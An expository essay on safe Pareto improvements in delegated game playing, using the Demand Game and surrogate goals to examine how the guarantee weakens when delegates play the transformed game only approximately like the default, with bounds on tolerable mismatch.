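# Is a safe Pareto improvement still safe if the new game is played only approximately like the old one?

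## What does a safe Pareto improvement promise, and what does it assume?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to a strategic interaction that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as it would have been otherwise. The idea applies when the parties, called principals, leave a decision to delegates, who may be human negotiators or computer programs. The principals agree to have their delegates play a different game from the one the principals actually face. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*.

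The safety depends on the claim that the delegates will play the new game just as they would have played the old one, with only the names of the actions changed. Oesterheld and Conitzer need this claim to hold with certainty. Real delegates may satisfy it only approximately, and to see what would then be lost, we first need the exact version.

### Games and delegates

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff from every outcome. An outcome is a combination of actions, one per player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating in this game.

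Two players who avoid dominated actions end up with 2 each, although 3 each was available. Moving from 2 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement because nobody loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer also count a change that leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, and they call an improvement strict if somebody gains.

Principals delegate because they trust someone else's judgement more than their own. By default they tell their delegates to play the game as well as possible, without saying how. Economists who study delegation usually worry that the delegate has interests of their own, but Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a delegate pursues whatever payoffs the principal specifies, perhaps because a contract pays the delegate accordingly. The principal can therefore specify payoffs that differ from the true ones, meaning what the outcomes are worth to the principal, and SPIs depend on this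 freedom.

### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, geologists have found oil in an empty desert between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without an army. The parliaments delegate the choice to commissions led by Alice and Bob. In the table, Aliceland picks the row and receives the first number in each cell.

| | Armed demand | Armed refrain | Unarmed demand | Unarmed refrain |
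|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Armed demand** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Armed refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Unarmed demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Unarmed refrain** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries are armed and make demands, they go to war. An armed country that meets an unarmed one invades it. These are the payoffs in the conference version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021). In their longer draft, dated December 2021, each side loses only 3 in a war, and the other payoffs are the same.

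The unarmed actions drop out at once. Refraining with an army pays 0, 1, 5 and 5 against the four things the other side might do. Demanding without one pays −5, −5, 1 and 2, and refraining without one pays −5, −5, 0 and 1. So the armed refrain strictly dominates both unarmed actions. (The paper remarks that the armed demand does so too. That is true when war costs 3. When it costs 5, the armed demand merely ties with the unarmed actions against an armed demand, which makes no difference to the argument.)

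The remaining two-by-two game has the structure of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Each country wants to demand if the other refrains, and to refrain if the other demands. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing only their own action. There are two obvious ones here, one in which Aliceland takes the desert and one in which Bobbesia does. In a third, both countries randomise, each demanding with probability 1/6, and war breaks out one time in 36. At a war cost of 3, each demands with probability 1/4, as in the journal article, and war breaks out one time in 16.

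### Why the principals do not simply estimate the odds

If the parliaments knew how Alice and Bob would play, they would not need an SPI. If both were sure of the randomising equilibrium, each would expect a payoff of 5/6 and would prefer a treaty under which Alice and Bob both refrain, which is worth 1 to each. But if Aliceland's parliament expects Alice to demand and Bob to refrain, it expects a payoff of 2 and has no reason to sign that treaty.

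Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe three ways such an agreement can fail. The players may have no idea how the game would go. They may each firmly expect their own favourite equilibrium, so that no agreement looks good to both. And even if their private beliefs are compatible, each has a motive to misreport them, since a player who claims to expect victory is also announcing that it intends to stand firm. An outsider who has to choose which game others will play faces the same difficulty. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who could play either Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. Which game is better for them depends on which equilibrium of Chicken they would reach.

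Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons to doubt that a rational principal should assign a probability to every possibility. The principals delegated because they could not or would not evaluate the game themselves, and game theory has no generally accepted procedure for choosing among equilibria. They call this situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty without them. They concede that some games have one equilibrium that stands out, and that somebody might argue for the randomising one in the symmetric Demand Game, but they claim that many games have no equilibrium that is so easy to single out.

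A principal who has no probabilities for different models of the delegates can still compare two options if one is at least as good as the other under every model the principal takes seriously. An SPI has to meet this demanding standard, which is why the theory is stated in terms of certainty, where most of economics would use expected payoffs.

### The transformed game

The parliaments can meet it in the Demand Game by instructing Alice and Bob to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were war. The delegates now face the game below. The last column shows what would have happened by default if they play both games in corresponding ways.

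| Outcome of the transformed game | Payoffs the delegates pursue | True payoffs | Corresponding default outcome and its payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand, unarmed | −5, −5 | 1, 1 | War: −5, −5 |
| Alice demands, Bob refrains | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | The same, armed: 2, 0 |
| Alice refrains, Bob demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | The same, armed: 0, 2 |
| Both refrain, unarmed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | The same, armed: 1, 1 |

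Alice and Bob have exactly the same incentives as before. If they would have blundered into war, they now blunder into an unarmed clash, which they are supposed to dread but which does their countries no harm, so each country is better off by 6. In the other three cases, nobody gains or loses.

Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5 against an armed neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine instructions that both sides can inspect. Each delegate must play the transformed game if the two instructions are identical, and otherwise arm and demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that instructions of this kind can produce any SPI while leaving neither principal able to gain by deviating. The proof requires that the default give each principal at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimise its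 payoff.

### The definitions and the theorem

Let G be the default game and G′ the transformed game. Let Π(G) and Π(G′) be the outcomes the delegates would reach in G and G′, respectively. The principals know neither outcome, so both are random variables. Let uᵢ be principal i's true payoff.

- G′ is a **safe Pareto improvement** on G if, with certainty, uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i. It is a strict one if, in addition, some principal gains with positive probability.
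- An **outcome correspondence** Φ assigns to each outcome a of G a set Φ(a) of outcomes of G′. It holds between the two games if, with certainty, Π(G′) lies in Φ(Π(G)).
- A correspondence that holds is **Pareto-improving** if every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal, for every outcome a of G.

If Φ(a) contains every outcome of G′, the correspondence holds trivially and is uninformative. If Φ(a) contains one outcome, we can predict exactly what the delegates would do in G′ from knowing that they would have reached a in G. If Φ(a) is empty, the delegates never reach a in G.

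Oesterheld and Conitzer's central result is that G′ is an SPI on G exactly when there is a Pareto-improving outcome correspondence from G to G′.

Suppose first that such a correspondence Φ holds. If the delegates would have reached outcome a in G, they reach an outcome in Φ(a) in G′, and every outcome in Φ(a) is at least as good as a for every principal. The outcome of G′ is therefore certain to be at least as good for every principal as that of G, so G′ is an SPI.

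Suppose that G′ is an SPI. For each outcome a of G, let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes of G′ that are at least as good as a for every principal. If a is the outcome of G, then the outcome of G′ is certain to be at least as good as a for every principal, so it is certain to lie in Φ(a). Therefore Φ holds, and it is Pareto-improving by construction.

The first half of the proof relies on certainty in the step from "the delegates would have reached a" to "the outcome in G′ lies in Φ(a)". If that step fails, even rarely, the proof puts no limit on what a principal loses when it does. Suppose Alice would have won the desert by default, for a payoff of 2, but gives way to Bob in the transformed game. Aliceland then gets 0, and has lost 2 by agreeing to a change that its parliament believed could not hurt. The second half derives the certainty of the correspondence from the certainty of the improvement.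 Every SPI therefore implies a correspondence, so one cannot construct an SPI that avoids claims about correspondence.

The second half also shows how closely the outcomes of the two games must correspond for the guarantee to hold. In the Demand Game, if the original outcome would have been war, any of the four outcomes of the transformed game is better for both countries. If both sides would have refrained, either mutual restraint or an unarmed clash is good enough, since each is worth 1 to both countries. But if one side would have taken the desert, only the outcome in which the same side takes it is good enough for both.

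### Two assumptions about the delegates

A correspondence is a claim about how particular delegates behave, so the payoffs alone cannot establish it. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive their correspondences from two assumptions.

The first assumption is that delegates never play strictly dominated actions, and that deleting such an action from the game would not change what they do. It can be applied repeatedly, since deleting some actions can make others strictly dominated. Game theorists seldom question this kind of elimination, and it never removes an action that is part of a Nash equilibrium. Still, the assumption is stronger than it may look. It implies, for instance, that delegates ignore how many worse alternatives an action beats. It also becomes implausible if the delegates can make binding commitments of their own, delegate further, or meet again, since players who meet repeatedly may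 have good reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. And it does not extend to weakly dominated actions, where some other action never does worse and sometimes does better. Deleting these in different orders can leave different games, so the same assumption about them would contradict itself.

The second assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games isomorphically once all strictly dominated actions have been eliminated. Two games are isomorphic if each player's actions in one can be matched with their actions in the other so that payoffs agree up to a positive rescaling and an added constant. In symbols, uᵢ(a) = λᵢvᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every player i and outcome a, where Φ is the matching, vᵢ is the payoff that player i's delegate pursues in the second game, λᵢ is positive, and cᵢ is a constant. Rescaling payoffs this way preserves each player's preferences, including preferences among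 gambles.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example where the scale does change. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. Halving every payoff and adding 2.5 gives each driver −2 in a crash and 4 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver now gets 3 and the other still gets 5. Neither driver is worse off in any outcome, and the players can bring about the new payoffs through binding commitments and side payments.

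The first assumption lets us reduce the default Demand Game to its armed part. That part is isomorphic to the transformed game, with both scales unchanged, so by the second assumption the delegates play the two alike. Both steps hold with certainty, so the resulting correspondence between the default and transformed games does too, and the table above shows that it is Pareto-improving. The transformed game is therefore an SPI, and a strict one if war had any chance of happening.

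Two games can be isomorphic in more than one way. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, renaming Rock as Paper, Paper as Scissors and Scissors as Rock gives the same game, but this doesn't imply that a player who plays Rock also plays Paper. So the assumption is only that the delegates follow some isomorphism, as in Assumption B of *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025). The ambiguity is harmless for the principals because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer prove, if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, then all of them are. The Demand Game has only one isomorphism in any case.

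Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a book to show that a delegate could satisfy both assumptions. Each page describes a game without dominated actions and recommends an action, and no two of these games are isomorphic. A delegate removes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the matching page, and follows its recommendation. Isomorphic games lead to the same page and so to corresponding actions. If a game calls for random play, the printer of the book rolled the dice in advance. This matters because delegates who rolled fresh dice for each game could demand with probability 1/6 and go to war equally often in both games, yet Alice might win the default game and Bob the transformed one. Equal frequencies, one of several weaker kinds of sameness, are therefore not enough for the guarantee.

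So the assumptions are consistent, but actual delegates may not satisfy them unless somebody builds the mapping into the delegates, as *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) does with programs that renegotiate bad outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) put both assumptions into the definition by counting a game as an SPI if, after elimination, it is isomorphic to the original and each outcome is better than the corresponding original one. This definition is tidier, and one can check it from the payoffs alone. But a game that meets it is guaranteed to improve on the original only if the delegates treat isomorphic games alike.

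### Labels and context

Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves raise the most natural doubt, which is that labels can affect how people play, and an isomorphism ignores labels. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on focal points, options that stand out for reasons other than their payoffs. Two people who win a prize only if they name the same side of a coin will mostly say "heads", although the game would be identical with the names reversed.

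They reply that one should count context as part of the game where it matters. Two games with the same payoffs but relevantly different contexts would then not be isomorphic in the required sense. The second assumption would either not apply to them or require the principals to translate the context along with the actions. The paper does not formalise context and assumes that it does not affect the decision.

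This works as a defence of the theorem, since the assumption no longer covers the troublesome cases, but it is less helpful to a principal deciding whether to sign. A transformed game nearly always comes with a different story, because the benefit comes from that difference. In the Demand Game, for example, unarmed leaders replace armies. Alice may know that her instructions rate a clash of leaders at −5 and still find it less frightening than a war. The parliaments would have to judge whether that difference is relevant, and they can't determine this from the payoff table.

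### One-sided changes and surrogate goals

The SPI in the Demand Game requires both parliaments to cooperate, but some other SPIs require only one principal to change anything. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two robots each choose one of two projects to work on while sharing a resource that Robot 1 is tempted to steal and Robot 2 can guard. By default, Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards. Their owners then get 2 and 4 if both robots work on the first project, 4 and 2 if both work on the second, and 1 each if they work on different ones. If Robot 1's owner forbids stealing, Robot 2 has no reason to guard, and both owners do better on either project. But the ban alone would change Robot 1's incentives for choosing a project, and Robot 2's owner might fear ending up with the worse one. So Robot 1's owner also instructs it to pursue the old payoffs. Robot 2's owner gets the old payoffs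 plus 1, so the new game is isomorphic to the old. Each owner gains at least 1 in every outcome, whereas in the Demand Game all the benefit comes from one of the four outcomes.

The best-known one-sided proposal, the surrogate goal, is older than the formal theory. A surrogate goal is an added goal that is meant to draw threats away from what the principal really values and that does the principal no harm if thwarted. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Oesterheld proposed the idea at CLR in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in his 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

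In Baumann's example, an agent called Alice wants money and, even more, to stay alive. Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice therefore gives herself an intense but pointless aversion to anyone making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If all goes well, Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay to prevent this, so the trick does not protect her money. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

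Here the death threat is the default threat and the threat involving the sphere is the surrogate threat, and the two have to correspond much as armed and unarmed demands do. Baumann wants Alice to respond to the surrogate threat as she would have responded to the default one, and he wants the new goal to make threatening her neither more nor less attractive. If it made threats less profitable, Bob might punish her for adopting it by targeting what she originally valued. If it made them more profitable, she would invite extortion. Baumann admits that this balance is hard to strike, since the price of platinum and the legal risks of murder do not move together. He hopes that future AI systems will work out the details or that the idea is "sufficiently robust to small perturbations".

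## What could "approximately the same play" mean?

Baumann's hope that surrogate goals will survive small perturbations is hard to assess until we know what counts as small. Similarly, a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes a surrogate goal as an "(approximate) SPI" but doesn't define the approximation. For an exact SPI, the outcome of the transformed game must lie in a set that depends on the default outcome, it must do so with certainty, and everything in that set must be at least as good for every principal as the default outcome. Each of these requirements could be relaxed, and the resulting conditions sound alike but protect the principals in different ways.

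### Four kinds of approximation

In the table below, Π(G) and Π(G′) are the outcomes of the default and transformed games, and Φ is the correspondence between them. The exact theory already covers vague correspondences. No published work on SPIs appears to define the other three conditions, so their definitions and the short arguments about them directly extend that theory.

| What is approximate | Condition | What each principal can count on |
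|---|---|---|
| The pairing of outcomes | Φ is Pareto-improving, and Π(G′) lies outside Φ(Π(G)) with probability at most ε | Doing at least as well as by default, with probability at least 1 − ε |
| The frequencies of outcomes | Φ is Pareto-improving and one-to-one, and the distributions of Φ(Π(G)) and Π(G′) are at most δ apart | An expected payoff at least as high as by default, minus at most an amount proportional to δ |
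| The payoffs | Π(G′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)), but outcomes in Φ(a) may be worse than a by up to η | Never losing more than η |
| The precision of the prediction | Π(G′) is certain to lie in Φ(Π(G)), but Φ(a) may contain many outcomes | Full safety if everything in Φ(a) is at least as good as a, and otherwise a limit on the loss |

The mismatch probability ε stays closest to the original theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem still holds in both directions, with the same proof, if we replace "with certainty" by "with probability at least 1 − ε". But the principals now need a probability, and the theory was meant for principals who lack them. A parliament that cannot say how likely war is may also be unable to say how likely a mismatch is. The natural fix is to require ε to be an upper bound on the mismatch probability under every model of the delegates that the principals take seriously.

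The distance δ between two distributions is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. If δ is zero, the delegates reach each outcome of the transformed game exactly as often as they would have reached the corresponding outcome of the original game. Each new outcome is at least as good for every principal as the one it replaces, so no principal's expected payoff falls.

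For an example with inexact payoffs, suppose that Aliceland would need private guards to hold the desert without an army, so that an unarmed victory is worth 1.9 to it instead of 2. The parliaments can still tell Alice and Bob to pursue the old payoffs. The delegates' incentives then stay the same, and Aliceland never loses more than 0.1. (If the payoffs that the delegates pursue also changed slightly, their play might change, which is a separate problem.) However, two changes that each lower a principal's payoff by at most 0.1 may together lower it by 0.2. This means that "at most 0.1 worse" isn't transitive, as a partial order has to be, so it doesn't fit the definition in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, which allows any partial order over outcomes.

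Vague correspondences are often harmless. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions, each outcome has at most one counterpart, but they point out that this would not hold under other plausible assumptions. Suppose Alice had an extra action that gave both countries the same payoffs as one of her armed actions whenever Bob was armed. We might not know which of the two she would choose, but nobody would have a reason to care.

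In other cases vagueness breaks the guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob each call heads or tails, and each gets 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. The transformed game adds 0.5 to every payoff. Of the two isomorphisms between the games, one keeps both players' labels and the other swaps both. Under the assumption in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, the two delegates follow the same isomorphism, so if they would have agreed in the old game, they still agree in the new one and both players gain 0.5. The looser assumption in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* lets each delegate's action follow a different isomorphism. Alice's delegate might then stay with heads while Bob's switches to tails, and an outcome worth 1 to each player becomes one worth 0.5.

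Even the trivial correspondence, which allows any outcome of the original game to be matched with any outcome of the transformed game, limits the loss in the Demand Game. If both countries would have armed, the best default payoff is 2 and the worst true payoff in the transformed game is 0, so neither country can lose more than 2, however the delegates play.

### Nobody observes both games

A mismatch probability is a claim about a counterfactual. Once the parliaments sign, Alice and Bob play the unarmed game, and nobody learns what they would have done with armies. Someone who observed a hundred disputes with armies and a hundred without would learn how often each outcome occurs under each arrangement, but not how any particular unarmed dispute would have ended with armies. Medical researchers likewise can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment.

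Computer programs are a partial exception, because a tester can run a deterministic program on both games from the same starting state and compare the results. But a program that draws fresh random numbers may play the same game differently on each run, and there may be no fact about what such a delegate would have done, apart from the probabilities.

Existing work on surrogate goals therefore compares probabilities. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested language models on 101 scenarios, each with a default threat and an equally costly surrogate threat. They sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate the squared difference between the probability that the model with the surrogate goal gives in to the surrogate threat and the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the default threat. Since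 the model either gives in or doesn't, the absolute difference between these probabilities is the total variation distance for that scenario.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda also defines its requirement in terms of probabilities. It calls a target's policy concession-equivalent if the target is equally likely to concede to a surrogate threat and to an equally credible default threat, with an adjustment for what the threats cost to carry out. A model that gives in to either threat half the time meets this definition, and its squared difference is zero. But it might give in to the surrogate threat exactly when it would have resisted the default one.

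### How much the frequencies reveal

We can still learn something about pairs from frequencies, and probability theory lets us work out exactly how much. A coupling of two distributions is a way of generating a pair of random outcomes, X and Y, so that X has one distribution and Y has the other. Here X is the default outcome, translated into the transformed game by Φ, and Y is the outcome of the transformed game. Two distributions usually have many couplings, each a different hypothesis about how the delegates' choices in the two games are linked.

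In any coupling, X and Y differ with probability at least δ, the total variation distance, and some coupling achieves exactly δ. *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) states the result in this form. Let p(b) and q(b) be the probabilities that X and Y, respectively, equal an outcome b. The probability that both equal b is at most the smaller of p(b) and q(b). These smaller values sum to 1 − δ over all outcomes, so X and Y agree with probability at most 1 − δ, which proves the lower bound.

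*Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026) describes a method that reaches this limit. With probability 1 − δ, the method draws one outcome from the overlap of the two distributions and uses it for both X and Y. Otherwise, it draws each from what remains of its own distribution after the overlap is removed. The remainders have no outcomes in common, so X and Y differ in exactly these cases.

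Levin's *Coupling* gives an example with two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities p and q. If we toss them independently, they differ with probability p + q − 2pq. We could instead pick one random number between 0 and 1 and let each coin show heads if the number is below that coin's probability of heads. The coins then differ only if the number falls between p and q, which has probability |p − q|, the lowest any method can achieve.

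Suppose Alice and Bob find an unarmed clash slightly less frightening than war, so each demands with probability 1/6 in the default game and 1/5 in the transformed one. Both refrain 69% of the time in the default game and 64% of the time in the transformed one, and the total variation distance between the outcomes is 5.4%. The mismatch probability can't be lower than that, but it can be much higher. If each delegate used one random number for both games, independently of the other delegate, the outcomes would fail to correspond 6.6% of the time. If each drew a new number for each game, that would rise to 51%. So we can use data on frequencies to refute the claim that mismatches are rare, but to establish it we also need to know where the delegates' randomness comes from.

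### The same odds, with fresh dice

Matching the frequencies exactly doesn't help with this. Suppose Alice and Bob would play the randomising equilibrium in both games, each rolling a die and demanding on a six, with a fresh roll for each game. In both games, both sides demand with probability 1/36, each side takes the desert alone with probability 5/36, and both refrain with probability 25/36, so the total variation distance between the two outcome distributions is zero.

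Each delegate makes the same choice in both games with probability 1/36 + 25/36, or 13/18. Both delegates do so with probability (13/18)², or about 52%, so the paired outcomes differ about 48% of the time. The table shows how many of 1,296 equally likely cases produce each pair of outcomes, and the change in Aliceland's true payoff for each pair.

| Default outcome | Unarmed clash | Alice takes the desert | Bob takes the desert | Both refrain |
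|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 1 (+6) | 5 (+7) | 5 (+5) | 25 (+6) |
| Alice takes the desert | 5 (−1) | 25 (0) | 25 (−2) | 125 (−1) |
| Bob takes the desert | 5 (+1) | 25 (+2) | 25 (0) | 125 (+1) |
| Both refrain | 25 (0) | 125 (+1) | 125 (−1) | 625 (0) |

Aliceland does worse in 280 cases (about 22%), better in 316 and equally well in 700. Bobbesia's figures are the same by symmetry. The two countries never both do worse, because their true payoffs in the transformed game always add up to 2 and their default payoffs never add up to more than 2. So exactly one of them does worse in about 43% of cases.

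Yet each country's expected payoff rises from 5/6 to 1. As a gamble, the transformed game differs from the default only in that a 1/36 chance of −5 becomes a 1/36 chance of 1. Any principal who prefers higher payoffs should prefer the new gamble, whatever their attitude to risk.

If each delegate instead rolled a single die and used the result in whichever game took place, the frequencies would be the same, but no country would ever do worse. Other ways of linking the choices could raise Aliceland's chance of doing worse to as much as 10/36, or 28%, which is not much higher than with independent rolls.

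Statisticians have studied the same distinction between distributions and pairings. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (Levis, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) considers policies that assign treatments at random. Two policies can assign treatments with the same frequencies but differ in how each person's new treatment relates to the one they would have received without the policy. One of the paper's pairings preserves rank, so the people who would have had the highest doses still get the highest doses. If the new distribution is at least as high as the old one at every rank, this pairing never lowers anyone's dose. Aliceland's payoffs can be paired in the same way, but the delegates' actual play may not follow that pairing.

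Their work also shows a weakness in the argument from expected payoffs. If unrecorded factors influence both who receives a treatment and how well they do, redrawing the treatments from exactly the observed distribution can change the average result. Something similar could happen to Aliceland. Suppose the desert holds more oil in some disputes than in others, and Alice tends to demand it when there is more. If she made unarmed demands just as often, but regardless of how much oil there was, Aliceland's expected payoff could fall even though the frequencies matched. The frequencies therefore need to match in each set of circumstances, not just overall.

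### Which guarantee should a principal want?

Oesterheld and Conitzer want an improvement that causes no regret even in the worst case, which favours a guarantee about pairs. If that guarantee is exact, new information also cannot undermine it. Aliceland's parliament would still be willing to sign if it found out that Alice would have won the default game. This matters because each parliament may expect its own side to win.

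A small mismatch probability protects the principals less well against such information. If mismatches have probability ε overall, their probability given some event can be as high as ε divided by the probability of that event. In the randomising equilibrium, Alice wins the default game with probability 5/36. A mismatch probability of 1% overall could therefore mean about 7% in the cases where she would have won, which are the cases Aliceland worries about. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the size of the loss, so a 1% chance of losing everything satisfies it just as a 1% chance of losing a little does.

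Expected payoffs take the size of a loss into account. And if the delegates really would have rolled dice, the regret in 22% of cases is hard to take seriously, because Aliceland had a 5/36 chance of winning the desert and still has one. Principals may be able to tell that their expected payoffs rise even if they can't assign the probabilities needed to calculate them. If the frequencies match and war has probability x by default, each country's expected payoff rises by 6x, whatever x is. The parliaments need to believe that the frequencies match, but they don't need to know what the frequencies are.

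A published definition of SPIs comes close to this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* defines an SPI as a change to the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off whichever programs they started with. The paper considers deterministic programs for simplicity, but notes that extending this to randomising ones is straightforward. If we then measure each player's payoff by its expected value, the example with fresh dice counts as an SPI, even though one country does worse in some of the pairs.

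A limit on losses requires no probabilities. It suits a principal who can bear a small loss but not a ruinous one. Aliceland, for example, could set aside 0.1 for the guards. But the limit permits a loss every time. If Alice always won the desert, Aliceland would pay for guards in every dispute and gain nothing. And a limit as large as the prize, such as the 2 that follows from the trivial correspondence, gives little reassurance.

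Sauerberg and Oesterheld use both worst cases and expected values, but to choose among SPIs that are already safe under the exact theory. Their algorithms can pick the SPI with the largest worst-case gain, or the one with the largest expected gain under beliefs that may differ between players. They accept a weaker guarantee only for an outsider. In one of their schemes, the outsider pays the players a fixed sum in advance and collects money from them if they crash in a game of Chicken. If a crash would bring in 24 and has probability 1/36, the contract is worth 2/3. The outsider can lose this bet, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld see no problem with that, because an outsider has no stake in the game and so no strategic reason to misstate the odds. The principals do have such reasons, so one cannot simply offer them the same kind of bet.

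The best standard for a principal seems to depend on what is settled before the delegates choose. This includes a delegate's character and information and any recommendation printed in advance, but not the result of a die that hasn't been rolled. It seems reasonable to require that, given everything already settled, the principal's expected payoff be at least as high in the transformed game as in the default. With Oesterheld and Conitzer's pre-printed book, this is the exact SPI condition, because the book settles every choice. If the choices instead depend on dice not yet rolled, the requirement permits the 22% of cases in which Aliceland does worse. A principal who could not survive a large loss might reasonably add a limit on losses.

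Most delegates fall in between, with some of their behaviour settled and some left to chance. Tests can approximate this standard by comparing frequencies separately for each situation. Oesterheld and colleagues do this by squaring the difference within each scenario before averaging, so giving in too often in one scenario doesn't offset giving in too rarely in another. But if the model's choice also depends on something the scenario leaves out, there could be a systematic loss even with a perfect score.

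## How much mismatch can the improvement absorb?

For a principal who judges by expected payoffs, an SPI can still be worthwhile despite occasional mismatches, because it usually brings some benefit that can offset the losses. No published work on SPIs appears to establish how many mismatches it would take to cancel that benefit, but a simple bound follows from the definitions.

### The expected-loss bound

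Let a be the outcome the delegates would have reached by default, Φ(a) the outcome of the transformed game that corresponds to it, and b the outcome they actually reach. Player i's margin at a is uᵢ(Φ(a)) − uᵢ(a), which is what the player gains if the delegates play as predicted. In an SPI no margin is negative. The player's total change in payoff has two parts:

uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a) = [uᵢ(Φ(a)) − uᵢ(a)] + [uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(Φ(a))]

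The first bracket is the margin. The second is zero unless there is a mismatch, and even then it is no lower than −Lᵢ, where Lᵢ is the gap between the player's best and worst true payoffs in the transformed game. Since mismatches have probability at most ε, taking averages gives

expected change ≥ expected margin − εLᵢ.

In the Demand Game, suppose war has probability p by default. Each country's margin is 6 if there would have been war and 0 otherwise, so the expected margin is 6p. True payoffs in the transformed game range from 0 to 2, so a mismatch lowers a country's payoff by at most 2. Each country's expected change is therefore at least 6p − 2ε, and neither loses on average if ε is at most 3p.

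If war has a probability of 10%, the benefit is worth 0.6 to each country and can absorb mismatches up to 30% of the time. If war has a probability of 0.1%, the benefit is worth 0.006, and the limit falls to 0.3%. A tester can run deterministic programs on both games, and nine matching results in a row would give 95% confidence that mismatches are rarer than 30%. Showing with the same confidence that they are rarer than 0.3% would take about 1,000 matching results in a row.

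We can't improve the bound without knowing more about the mismatches. Suppose Alice would win the desert whenever there was no war, and every mismatch gives it to Bob instead. Aliceland's expected change is then exactly 6p − 2ε. Bobbesia's is 6p + 2ε, because the true payoffs in the transformed game always add up to 2 and a mismatch only moves payoff from one country to the other.

Most patterns of error are less harmful than the worst case. A mismatch lowers Aliceland's payoff by at most 2 if Alice would have won, by at most 1 if both sides would have refrained or both would have fought, and not at all if Bob would have won. If mismatches are equally likely in all these cases and the delegates would have played the randomising equilibrium, the average loss from a mismatch is at most 1. The benefit can then offset an ε of up to 1/6, or 17%, compared with 8% under the general bound. When the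 delegates randomised independently in each game, 48% of the outcomes failed to correspond, but the errors cancelled out and both countries kept their whole expected gain. A mismatch probability above 3p therefore doesn't prove that either country loses.

The largest loss is 2 only if both armies stay at home. If the delegates disagreed about which game they were playing, an armed neighbour could invade an unarmed country, which might then lose as much as 7.

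### The probability of conflict returns

The bound is awkward to use because the tolerable error is a multiple of the probability of war, and Oesterheld and Conitzer designed SPIs for principals who are unable or unwilling to say how likely war is.

The problem is worst for a parliament that is certain its own side would win, and so puts p at zero. An exact SPI would leave it no worse off, so it has no reason to refuse. But if there is any chance of a mismatch, it expects the SPI to leave it worse off, because it sees no war for the transformed game to prevent. SPIs were supposed to handle the case of two confident parliaments, which was the hardest for ordinary agreements.

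Even if an outsider puts p at 10%, the delegates' characters may already determine that Alice would demand and Bob would refrain. There would then have been no war, so Aliceland bears the risk of a mismatch for no benefit. The bound 6p − 2ε averages this case with others in which Aliceland escapes a war, so it would not satisfy a principal who wants the expected payoff to be at least as high given everything already settled.

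A partial reply is that the principals need only a lower bound on p. A parliament that considers war at least 1% likely can accept an ε of 3% without choosing among equilibria or estimating how often its side would win. The two parliaments also needn't agree on the bound. If one thinks war is at least 2% likely and the other at least 40%, both can accept an ε of 6%.

ε must be at most 3p under each model of the delegates that a parliament takes seriously. This is easier to satisfy than the requirement that the highest plausible ε be at most three times the lowest plausible p. For example, delegates who follow a firm convention about who gives way would seldom fight, but they might also seldom deviate. A parliament would need some reason to believe that delegates who seldom fight also seldom deviate.

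The severity of the conflict matters as much as its probability. If each country's payoff from war is −W, the margin is W + 1 and the tolerable ε is (W + 1)p/2. With W = 3, as in the journal version of the Demand Game, that is 2p. With W = 999 it is 500p, so mismatches would be tolerable half the time even if the probability of war were only 0.1%. The improvement can therefore tolerate frequent mismatches even when conflict is rare, provided that the conflict is severe enough and each mismatch does little harm.

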